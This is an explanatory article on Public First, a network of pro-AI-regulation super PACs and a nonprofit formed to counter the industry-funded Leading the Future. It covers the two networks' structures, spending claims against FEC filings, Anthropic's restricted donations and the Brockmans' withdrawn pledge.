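# Public First and the political groups formed to counter Leading the Future

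## Leading the Future and the founding of Public First

Public First is a network of US political groups that backs candidates who favour rules on AI companies. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, launched it in November 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had started that network three months earlier to elect candidates who favour light regulation. Both networks spent millions of dollars on the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Public First's best-known donor is Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival. Other pro-regulation groups followed, including Guardrails Alliance, which launched in June 2026 with backing from technology workers.

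### Super PACs, nonprofits and preemption

Both networks combine super PACs with nonprofits, and the difference matters for what the public can find out about their donors.

A super PAC is a political committee that may take unlimited contributions from individuals, companies and unions, according to *Political Action Committees (PACs)* by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. It cannot give money to a candidate, but it can pay for independent expenditures, which are ads and other messages that openly urge the election or defeat of a particular candidate. It may not coordinate this spending with the candidate, and under the rules in USAFacts' *Super PAC definition*, even an ad that a candidate suggests counts as coordination. Super PACs date from 2010, when a federal appeals court struck down contribution limits for groups that only make independent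 expenditures. They must report their donors to the FEC.

A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" nonprofit, named after a section of the tax code. IRS guidance allows it to lobby as its main activity and to do some campaign work, as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. It generally does not have to name its donors, which is why people call its election spending dark money. It can also give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as the donor, while the nonprofit's own donors stay anonymous.

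Much of the policy fight between the networks concerns preemption, the power of Congress to override state laws. The Center for American Progress (2025) distinguishes preemption, which replaces state statutes with federal ones, from a moratorium, which temporarily pauses the states' authority. In 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision that July. In December, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The White House then asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a framework quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. The framework would leave states some powers, such as enforcing fraud and child protection laws.

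### Leading the Future and its model

Leading the Future went public in late August 2025, a few weeks after the moratorium failed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon* that OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had both supported the moratorium. The network opened with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first backers were Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. By April 2026 the network put its total at more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

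Two strategists, one from each party, run Leading the Future. Zac Moffatt heads a Republican digital consultancy and worked on Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. According to the launch release, published in Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), super PACs would support and oppose candidates in primaries and general elections, while 501(c)(4)s would develop policy, score legislators on their votes and answer critics. The group would start work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

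Most of the election money goes through the lead committee to separate arms for each party. Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) reports that the committee had paid out about $52 million by the eve of the election. Of that, $20 million went to Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters, and another $20 million to American Mission, which addresses Republicans. The nonprofit arm, Build American AI, began in October 2025 with plans for an eight-figure advertising budget. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), its job is to run issue ads supporting federal rather than state regulation. Another super PAC, Building the Future, started running ads in October 2026 for candidates who favour data centres.

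Leading the Future presents itself as a supporter of national AI regulation, and its leaders object to a "patchwork" of state rules. Vlasto promised in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that its candidates would pass a "strong and smart national regulatory framework for AI". Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an entry in a newsletter's database of political spending, describes the network less favorably, as pushing a single federal framework chiefly to head off stricter state rules on matters such as consumer protection and liability. Both descriptions could be accurate. The effect of a national framework would depend on what it required of AI companies, but the launch release promised a "high-level policy agenda" without naming any rule the network would accept.

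Leading the Future is modelled on Fairshake, the super PAC through which the cryptocurrency industry spent about $135 million around the 2024 elections. Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors, and Vlasto is also a spokesman for it. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who then lost California's Senate primary, and it helped to unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and crypto sceptic. Conway, who had given Fairshake $500,000, broke with the group over the campaign against Brown in an angry email to its other funders, according to Sludge's *AI Industry Picks Up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (2025). A year later he was funding Leading the Future alongside those same funders.

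In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, Daniel Eth explains how such spending changes policy. The committee picks out politicians who are good or bad on its issue, then runs ads about whatever voters in that district care about most, such as healthcare or inflation. It doesn't need to persuade voters of anything about crypto or AI, because the intended audience is other politicians. They see a colleague lose after millions of dollars in attack ads, or win with millions in help, and adjust their positions. This can work even if the ads didn't decide the race, as long as politicians suspect that they did.

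Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and cites two ads from Leading the Future's network, neither of which mentions AI. In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The same committee funded both ads.

The network's conduct over New York's RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, also looks more like deterrence than ordinary lobbying. The network's first announced target was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-sponsored the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul then got lawmakers to weaken the bill's reporting requirements and penalties. According to a news article on the congressional website of Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, Leading the Future supported the final law but still opposed one of the lawmakers behind the earlier version. This suggests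 that the network wanted more than changes to this one law.

### Carson and Stewart launch a counterweight

The response took shape within three months. AI safety activists, donors with loose ties to the effective altruism movement and Anthropic employees had been discussing how to counter Leading the Future, according to a New York Times report cited in Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C*. Some of them joked about calling the new group "z16a", which is a16z with the letters swapped. Carson told the Times that he was talking to wealthy donors across the industry, including people at OpenAI. The first goal was to raise $50 million, and he hoped eventually to match Leading the Future's $100 million.

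Carson represented Oklahoma in the House as a Democrat, and Stewart represented Utah as a Republican. Stewart also had standing on AI among Trump's supporters. In October 2025 the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president, had made him chair of its new AI team. *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025) presented the team as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI while promoting transparency.

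In their launch release, the two men promised to back candidates who would stand up to those trying to "buy their way out of sensible AI regulation", a phrase quoted in Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. Stewart called for "meaningful oversight of the most powerful technology ever created". Carson spoke of "guarding against risks to our children, jobs, national security, and humanity". Given who was in the coalition, his list had to range from everyday worries to possible human extinction.

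Early reports describe two super PACs and a nonprofit with the name Public First, while later ones count three super PACs. The difference is one of timing. The Republican super PAC, Defending Our Values, registered on November 25, 2025, and Citation Needed dates the registration of a bipartisan super PAC, itself named Public First, to December 12. The nonprofit now goes by Public First Action. Stewart leads the Republican arm and Carson the Democratic one, Jobs and Democracy, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The result closely resembles the network it opposes:

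| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Leading the Future, a super PAC | Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) |
| Democratic super PAC | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican super PAC | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Other parts | Build American AI, a 501(c)(4); Building the Future, a super PAC | Public First, a bipartisan super PAC |

The most important difference, shown in the top row, is that Leading the Future's lead committee must disclose its donors. Public First Action does not have to, and it passes money to its super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* described this as ironic for a group that wants AI companies to be more open.

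Public First adopted the method as well as the structure. Koltai found its party arms running ads in Texas for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred. Each ad included a line on Trump suited to its intended voters, and the ads again did not mention AI. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) accordingly treats OpenAI's and Anthropic's circles as one small group of donors following the crypto industry's example. This comparison leaves aside the differences in what the two networks want from politicians. Public First offers legislators protection from the kind of attack that Fairshake made famous. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) quotes Carson as saying that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

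### What Public First wants

Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* lists four policy priorities for Public First Action.

Public First Action wants the public to be able to see more of what AI companies are doing, especially the developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models. It lists "Accountability and Transparency" first among the issues on its website, according to Transformer. California adopted a transparency law in autumn 2025 with disclosure requirements for the major AI companies.

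Public First also opposes preemption unless a strong federal standard replaces the state laws. This is its most direct clash with Leading the Future, though both networks say they would accept national rules. Carson said that if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach to these problems", preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". *Our Priorities*, the platform of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sets much the same condition. The two networks disagree about what Congress must put in place before the states lose their powers. Public First Action complains that Leading the Future talks about a federal standard in public but fights regulation outright in private.

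A Senate draft from September 2026 suggests a possible bargain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws but also place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Both the draft and the White House framework involve preemption, but the draft's national standard is far from the "minimally burdensome" one in the framework.

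The third priority is export controls on AI chips, to keep the most capable hardware away from foreign adversaries. Leading the Future also invokes China, but as a reason to avoid rules that would slow American developers. The last priority is regulation of the gravest risks. Axios gives the example of biological weapons developed with the help of AI.

In February 2026 Public First Action also began sending candidates a questionnaire that covers more than these four priorities. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* reports that the group asks candidates for Congress, governor and attorney general about protecting children, effects on the workforce and whistleblower protections, as well as transparency and the split between federal and state power.

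The network released its first two ads at the same time, and both supported Republicans. The ad from Defending Our Values backed Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska senator up for re-election who wants to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips. That choice follows from the network's export-control priority.

The other ad is harder to explain. Public First Action itself paid for it in Tennessee, where Senator Marsha Blackburn was running for governor, and it supported two of her bills. The Kids Online Safety Act matches the concern for children in Carson's launch statement and in the questionnaire, though child safety is not among the four priorities on the Axios list. Her TRUMP America AI Act would write into law the president's call for a national framework, which came in the same executive order that targeted state AI laws. A group that opposes weak preemption could support such a bill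 only if it thought the bill's federal rules were strong enough, or if it valued an ally in the president's party more than agreement on every clause. Still, both ads concerned technology policy, unlike the later ones for De La Cruz and Allred.

### Eth's case for the smaller fund

Eth had expected the AI industry to become almost as politically dominant as crypto, but the launch of Public First changed his mind. Within days, he argued that Public First could compete effectively with less money, and that the two funds together might even leave supporters of regulation stronger. His argument depends mostly on three of the six reasons he gave.

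Political spending has diminishing returns. The first ads for an unknown candidate help a great deal by making the name familiar. Later ads help less because they reach voters who already know the name. Money also goes further in primaries than in general elections, and a fund will normally spend first on the races it cares about most. Suppose, for illustration, that influence grows with the square root of spending. Then $50 million buys about 71% of the influence that $100 million buys. With diminishing returns, the results should be closer than the budgets, and the smaller fund should get more for each dollar. But more money still buys more influence, so Eth needs the voters to put the smaller fund ahead.

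Eth holds that in nearly every poll, both Republicans and Democrats are sceptical of AI and want more regulation of it. Pew Research Center polling cited by Urwin supports the claim about scepticism. Half of Americans feel more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, with almost no gap between the parties. Candidates face a difficult choice when all the money is on one side and the voters are on the other, but once there is money on both sides, they can go with the voters and still have a well-funded ally. If Eth is right, candidates will move towards safeguards, and help from Leading the Future will become a liability. He saw an early sign of the latter in Bores, who was already campaigning on the network's opposition to him.

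People can want AI regulation and still vote on the price of groceries, so it matters how much attention AI gets. Eth expects spending by either side to make AI more prominent, and a fight between two large super PACs to make a good story in itself. As more people base their votes on AI, politicians have more reason to heed voters over donors. If he is right, AI should become a subject that candidates raise themselves and that some voters act on. The ads can't draw much attention to AI, since so many of them never mention it. The attention would have to come from press coverage of the spending, or from candidates who make the spending an issue.

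Eth's remaining reasons are more speculative. He thinks most politicians privately lean towards regulation, so they should need little persuading once they have political cover. He expects Leading the Future to spend some of its money on fights that Public First will stay out of, such as those over data centres and energy. The later creation of Building the Future is an example of such spending. He also thinks politicians had always assumed that the AI industry could spend heavily on elections, but would be surprised by a serious fund on the other side. On that view, if the challengers had $50 million against $100 million, politicians would give more weight to the amount they had raised than to the gap.

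All of this assumes that Public First stays the smaller fund. Eth thought it could match Leading the Future dollar for dollar, because its potential donors included early investors in Anthropic and OpenAI, and perhaps Anthropic itself. If it did, by his reasoning, it should win comfortably.

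## Public First's funding claims, its filings and Anthropic's gifts

By its own figures, Public First reached its first fundraising goal of $50 million within five months of its launch. In February 2026 Carson told the New York Times that the group had raised nearly that much, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Axios reported that by April he was claiming more than $50 million in cash. In June the group announced that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. After the November election it said it had spent more than $63 million.

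It isn't always clear whose money these figures cover. Transformer asked whether the February figure referred to the nonprofit or the super PACs, and how much of the money could go to elections. The group's spokesperson answered neither question.

The June figure doesn't include Anthropic's second gift of $20 million, which came in July, so the total should have passed $100 million that month. Leading the Future had claimed $140 million in April. If both networks' claims are right, Public First was still the smaller fund, but by less than the two-to-one ratio Eth had considered.

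### The gap between the claims and the filings

FEC filings show much smaller numbers. In April, Transformer found $3.48 million in election spending by the three super PACs. By late June, the campaign-finance nonprofit OpenSecrets had counted $16.6 million, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) put the total at $20 million by the end of that month. An October copy of writer Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed lists $23.3 million in independent expenditures across 14 races. About two-thirds of that supported Democrats, and more than half went to help one candidate, Alex Bores.

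White's figure probably predates October, because the entry lists only the first of Anthropic's two gifts and its latest dated contribution is from June 22. The entry also leaves out some income, since it shows the super PACs spending $23.3 million after raising only $12.9 million. The gap is largest at Jobs and Democracy, the Democratic arm, which appears to have raised $2.9 million and spent $16 million.

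Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports two transfers that could explain this. In the second quarter of 2026, Jobs and Democracy received nearly $10 million from Public First Action and $3.3 million from the bipartisan super PAC. If the tracker missed both, the arm's income was about $16 million, which matches its spending.

Later election spending therefore explains some of the difference between $23.3 million and $63 million, but not all of it. According to White's tracker, cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on House and Senate races over the whole cycle. Leading the Future spent at least $34 million of that, with more than $24 million going to primaries by the end of June, by CNBC's count, and about $10 million to the general election. This leaves at most $45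 million for Public First and every other AI group, so at least $18 million of the $63 million must have gone to something other than independent expenditures in federal races.

The true amount is probably larger, because the $45 million also has to cover groups such as Guardrails Alliance. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported in mid-October that AI safety groups and individual donors had together spent $48 million on the cycle's races, less than Public First alone later claimed. A burst of spending in the last three weeks could have narrowed the gap, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that, as of late October, the two networks had cut back sharply after spending $50.7 million on the primaries.

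The rest of the money most likely went to the nonprofit's own campaigns. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Issue campaigns like this don't count as independent expenditures, and neither do lobbying, polling and salaries. However, the $15 million was a budget, and the group may not have spent it all by November.

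State races are another possibility. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that super PACs on both sides of the AI debate were trying to influence some of them. Public First Action had also paid for the ad supporting Marsha Blackburn for governor of Tennessee. Trackers built on federal filings miss such spending, but researchers could look for it in each state's records.

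Nobody outside the group can verify the nonprofit's fundraising or issue advertising in the same way. Its annual tax return will eventually give total income and spending, but it won't name the donors. Until then, the group is the only source for the $80 million and much of the $63 million.

### From a donor to an ad

Suppose someone gives $1 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit, which passes it on to the super PAC Jobs and Democracy. The super PAC tells the FEC that it received $1 million from Public First Action. It then buys an ad supporting a House candidate and reports the amount and the candidate's name. A voter who sees the ad can trace it to Jobs and Democracy and then to Public First Action, but not to the original donor.

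Jobs and Democracy received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit in the second quarter, with no original donor named. The $3.3 million from the bipartisan super PAC is easier to trace because that committee has to name its own donors. The nonprofit's money made up about three-quarters of the total from these two sources.

Even when donors are named, the disclosure can come late. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to the bipartisan super PAC on May 4. The filing that named him appeared on July 15, three weeks after the New York primary in which Jobs and Democracy spent most of its money.

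The super PACs also kept little cash of their own. They ended June with about $2 million between them, according to figures in Axios, while Leading the Future's lead committee had $31.5 million. If Carson's April claim was right, those balances made Public First look almost broke when most of the network's money was in the nonprofit, which could give the super PACs more when they needed it for a race. The arrangement hides the network's reserves from its opponents and from voters.

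### Anthropic's two gifts

Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million gift on February 12. It described Public First Action as a bipartisan nonprofit that would "support public education about AI", promote safeguards and help keep America ahead. The announcement didn't mention candidates, elections or any restriction on how the group could use the money.

Reporters took Anthropic's $20 million donation to be election money. Rozen (2026) wrote in the Reuters story *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* that the company would spend the money "to back U.S. political candidates", attributing this to the company's statement. Birnbaum's Bloomberg story had a similar headline, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, and the trade magazine CIO Insider published *Anthropic puts $20 million into a super PAC operation* (2026).

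Public First announced its ads for Blackburn and Pete Ricketts on the same day. Anthropic complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side, and presented Public First Action as the group that would fill the gap. Leading the Future was using its resources to elect and defeat candidates, so readers could reasonably, but mistakenly, assume that Anthropic was paying for the same thing.

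The restriction became public two months later, after Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the laws that bar government contractors from making political contributions. A spokesperson replied that the company had restricted the donation "from being used to influence federal elections". The question suggests a legal reason for the restriction, though Anthropic attributed it to the nonprofit's mission of educating the public.

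In July, Anthropic (2026) announced the second $20 million and wrote that neither gift could be used to "influence the election of any candidate for federal, state, or local office". This limit was broader than the one described in April, under which Anthropic's money could have paid for an ad in a governor's race, such as the Blackburn ad. The July wording would rule that out unless the ad counted as advocacy for her bills. Anthropic may have described the same terms more fully in July, but it hasn't published the gift agreement, so outsiders can't tell.

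Education can also be hard to distinguish from electioneering. Transformer cites a Public First Action campaign whose ads told viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like" Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, and asked them to call and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. Because the ads didn't tell anyone how to vote, they would not necessarily count as political activity under IRS rules. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group that supports AI* (2026) notes that such nonprofits may run issue ads. A restricted gift could plausibly pay for an ad that praises a politician by name in an election year.

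### How a restricted gift can free money for elections

A gift restricted to one purpose can free up other donors' money for another. Suppose other donors have given Public First Action $60 million, and it plans to spend $40 million on public education and $20 million on elections. Anthropic then gives $20 million that can only be spent on education. The group can use that gift for half of its education budget and move $20 million of the other donors' money to elections. This would double its election budget to $40 million while complying with the gift's conditions.

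The gift frees money for elections only if other donors give money without conditions and the gift replaces education spending that the group would have done anyway. If Public First Action instead adds $20 million of education work to its original plan, its election budget stays at $20 million.

The nonprofit is also subject to the tax rule against campaigning as a primary activity, which people usually take to mean that election work must stay below half of its total spending. The group in the example has already reached that limit, with $40 million for elections and $40 million for other work. A second restricted gift of $20 million would bring the total to $100 million and raise the limit on election spending to just under $50 million, so each additional restricted dollar allows only about fifty cents more election spending. Transformer wrote that the real limit might be much lower.

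Political spending probably wasn't close to half of Public First Action's total by the summer. Its known transfer to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter was an eighth of the $80 million it claimed to have raised, though the test applies to spending rather than fundraising. The gift could therefore have freed nearly its full value for other uses, if the group had already planned to spend enough of its own money on education work. Outsiders can't tell how much it did free without the nonprofit's accounts.

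When Transformer broke the news in April, it suggested that Public First might be a "paper tiger". Journalists, donors and politicians had credited the group with Anthropic's money, and neither Anthropic nor Public First had corrected them. The criticism of their silence holds up. By Eth's reasoning, a deterrent works through what politicians believe about it, so the group benefited from the misunderstanding whether or not it meant to. But Public First found a good deal of election money from sources other than Anthropic, and the prediction of weakness looked wrong by the end of June, when CNBC put Public First's super PACs at $20 million and Leading the Future's at just over $24 million.

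### Gifts from Amodei and Anthropic's staff

Some of that money came from people who work at Anthropic. The company's restriction doesn't apply to their personal gifts, and a super PAC can spend them on elections. Transformer's *Anthropic*, a list compiled from FEC records, has these contributions to the network's super PACs:

| Donor | Public First | Jobs and Democracy | Defending Our Values |
|---|---|---|---|
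| Dario Amodei, chief executive | $1,000,000 | | |
| Peter Lofgren | $999,900 | | $5,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | $500,000 | | |
| Jan Leike | $400,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | $250,000 | | |
| Adam Jermyn | $5,000 | | |
| Total | $3,154,900 | $100,000 | $105,000 |

Press totals are harder to interpret. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports $1 million from Amodei and more than $2 million from five other employees, matching the first column. Axios gives "more than $2 million" as the combined total from employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which is roughly right if it excludes Amodei but otherwise too low. Both articles leave out the $205,000 that went to the two party arms.

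Some accounts also don't distinguish a company's donations from its employees'. Citation Needed groups the $3,154,900 under "Anthropic PBC", although individuals gave all of it. The Washington Examiner describes a $5,000 gift as coming from OpenAI, while Axios attributes the OpenAI money to employees.

In April, Anthropic set up AnthroPAC, a conventional corporate PAC that can give directly to candidates. Employees fund it voluntarily, up to $5,000 each per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). AnthroPAC is separate from Public First and far smaller. Transformer lists about $360,000 in employee contributions to it.

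### Whose interests the network serves

Citation Needed reports that critics have accused Public First of promoting Anthropic's business in the name of safety, and describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. White told NPR, in a report that Michigan Public carried, that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

Parts of the policy agenda suit Anthropic. Export controls on chips would hold back its Chinese competitors. In the July announcement, Anthropic also called for action against distillation attacks, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. That would directly protect Anthropic's products. Anthropic shares the priorities it attributed to Public First Action in February, so a legislator who adopts the group's platform adopts much of the company's.

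Anthropic had already denied in February that the policies were for its own benefit, writing that they would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also wanted transparency rules to apply only to developers of the most powerful models, to avoid burdening smaller firms. By July it was proposing broader requirements. Developers of models that pose catastrophic risks would have to test them, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. Governments could impose civil penalties and ultimately block a dangerous model.

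These rules would cost Anthropic money and could stop it from releasing a product, which counts against the simplest version of the objection, that the company wants rules only for others. But a rule that binds every leading developer can still help the one that finds it easiest to comply. If Anthropic already does most of the required testing, the same law would cost OpenAI more. A company can also believe in a policy and profit from it, so evidence of one motive doesn't rule out the other.

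Anthropic's corporate gift made up only $20 million of the more than $80 million Public First claimed in June, so at least three-quarters of the money came from elsewhere. The second gift would have raised the company's share to about 40% at most. On those figures, "funded chiefly" is too strong, at least for Anthropic as a company. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also given. The filings confirm a small part of this other funding, including $250,000 from someone at Google DeepMind and $500,000 that Citation Needed lists under the University of California, presumably from someone who works there.

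Other pro-safety donors also describe motives unrelated to Anthropic. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi he began giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He feared a repeat of 2024, when crypto money had outsized influence on candidates' positions. He supports politicians of both parties who seem open to taking AI risks seriously. His account fits Carson's description of the network as protection for legislators, though Curi doesn't identify him as a donor to Public First.

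This defence is hard to check because Public First keeps most of its donors' names secret. The unnamed $60 million could have come from hundreds of people with no stake in any AI company, or largely from a few early investors in Anthropic, a group Eth had named as likely donors. Public First could settle much of the question by publishing its donors' names.

Anthropic disclosed both gifts even though the law didn't require it to. It deserves some credit for this, since outsiders would otherwise know of no corporate donor to the nonprofit. But it left the most important condition on the first gift out of its announcement, and explained that condition only when a reporter asked about a possible legal problem.

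## How the groups describe OpenAI's link to Leading the Future

Critics tie Public First to Anthropic, and Public First's allies similarly tie Leading the Future to OpenAI, citing the money it received from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Opponents of the network's spending say that billionaires are using it to buy elections, that it is meant to scare legislators into silence, and that it contradicts OpenAI's stated mission. Only the last complaint depends on whether the money counts as OpenAI's.

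### What the critics object to

Guardrails Alliance makes the broadest accusation. According to Axios, one of its aims is to fight what it sees as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. In their launch release for Public First, Carson and Stewart made the narrower accusation that their opponents were trying to "buy their way out of sensible AI regulation". An industry can do that without choosing who wins elections, as long as the winners don't regulate it. The narrower wording also suits Public First better, since a network that takes million-dollar gifts would have trouble objecting to all rich donors.

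Carson's promise that no official who backs safeguards will "stand alone" assumes that such officials face intimidation. Some donors to the pro-regulation side share that concern. They told Curi, whose October article reported the $48 million in spending by AI safety groups and individuals, that they were motivated mainly by fear that industry money would silence candidates on an unpopular technology, rather than by party loyalty or specific policies. Jacob Eliosoff, the crypto investor, said he stepped in because politicians might face "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity that's going to go after them".

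The $48 million includes gifts from AI researchers, among them Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood, an AI safety organisation. A few interviews can't establish why everyone else gave. But the fear was reasonable, because Leading the Future's first announced target was the co-sponsor of a state AI safety bill. Curi also writes that earlier in the year the industry side seemed to favour "veiled threats" against pro-regulation candidates.

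OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Carson and Stewart don't seem to have accused the company of betraying it, and they had a practical reason not to, since Carson was looking for donors at OpenAI. Some of its employees later gave to his side. Guardrails Alliance has instead criticised Leading the Future for taking industry money.

The closest thing to the mission complaint came from OpenAI employees, who criticised Brockman's gift as an attempt by the leadership to block AI regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's policy statements strengthen the criticism. In June the company said it supported "rigorous testing of powerful AI systems" and strong safety standards, while money from Brockman, its president, was helping to fund attacks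 on a legislator who had tried to put such rules into law.

### Whether OpenAI backs Leading the Future

The label "OpenAI-backed" is common. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the super PACs as "backed by OpenAI and a16z". Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, a guide to the groups in AI politics, calls the network's funding "venture capital and OpenAI money", although the gifts she lists came from individuals. Sledge is more exact, writing that OpenAI's president and the company's investors bankrolled the network. The largest known sums are these:

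| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, the company | None | OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny any company gift |
| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | Paid in 2025 |
| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | Paid in 2025 |
| The Brockmans' second gift | $25 million | Promised for 2026, not paid |
| Marc Andreessen | $25 million | Paid |
| Ben Horowitz | $25 million | Paid |

OpenAI set out its position on June 1 in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company said it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and had no employee-funded PAC. It said the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future "in a personal capacity", and that OpenAI neither directed the network nor had "visibility into their operations". It added that no outside political group spoke for the company.

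That statement didn't mention political nonprofits. Leading the Future has one, Build American AI, whose executive director, Nathan Leamer, had told a reporter on May 3 that he had four funders and "OpenAI is just one of them", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. He later said the network's corporate funders "all have a say", though they dealt directly with its two strategists, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto.

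Both organisations contradicted him. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told Transformer that OpenAI had never funded any part of the network, including its nonprofits, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

Leamer may have been using OpenAI's name as shorthand for Brockman. He says Leading the Future funds Build American AI, so Brockman's money could have reached Leamer that way. But this wouldn't explain his remark that the corporate funders have a say, which contradicts Hunt's denial. Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't check who is right. The Campaign Legal Center includes OpenAI among the companies and individuals who together gave more than $180 million to industry super PACs and dark money groups,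 but the combined figure doesn't show how much OpenAI gave, if anything.

The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its role in creating Leading the Future. It pointed out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had supplied $25 million of the roughly $75 million the network had raised. Supplying a third of the money gave Brockman an obvious stake in the network, but it doesn't show that OpenAI helped to set it up.

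The investors' money is even weaker evidence of a link to OpenAI. Andreessen and Horowitz founded a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, but the firm also has stakes in many other technology companies, so their support for light regulation would make sense even if OpenAI didn't exist.

"Backed by OpenAI's president" is therefore accurate, while "backed by OpenAI" goes beyond the evidence. The same distinction is less flattering to Public First, whose nonprofit received $40 million from Anthropic itself, though on the condition that none of it went to elections. Anthropic's chief executive gave another $1 million that could be spent on elections. Leading the Future has much less company money behind it than Public First but has received far more election money from a single executive's household.

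### The Brockmans' second $25 million

Gizmodo reported that Brockman told Wired he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI. Leading the Future said that he and his wife would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February, Leading the Future told the New York Times that it expected the second half by the end of March. The money hadn't arrived by the end of June.

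Brockman had begun to distance himself in May, when he said in an interview that he didn't agree with all of Leading the Future's spending decisions. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed the company's statement for employees on June 1. Ten days after the statement appeared, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the way the network kept reflecting on OpenAI and distracting people there. He said that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he had been thinking hard about "how to turn the ship on it", a line quoted in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

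The public learned of the decision only on September 30, when the Times reported it. The Brockmans and Leading the Future declined to comment. Curi attributes the withdrawal partly to a revolt inside OpenAI, and Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company.

The dates better support the part about inside pressure. Brockman sent his message around June 11, a week before the Times covered the launch of Guardrails Alliance, and news of OpenAI employees' donations to the group came out in July. The group's public campaign can't have caused the June decision. It may have helped keep Brockman from reversing it, which the words "at this time" left him free to do.

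By the autumn, a new gift would have been harder to defend. In September, about a hundred Democratic campaign staffers signed an open letter urging party leaders to refuse Leading the Future's money. The same month, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company was backing two bipartisan bills to require independent audits of AI labs, as Yildirim recounts.

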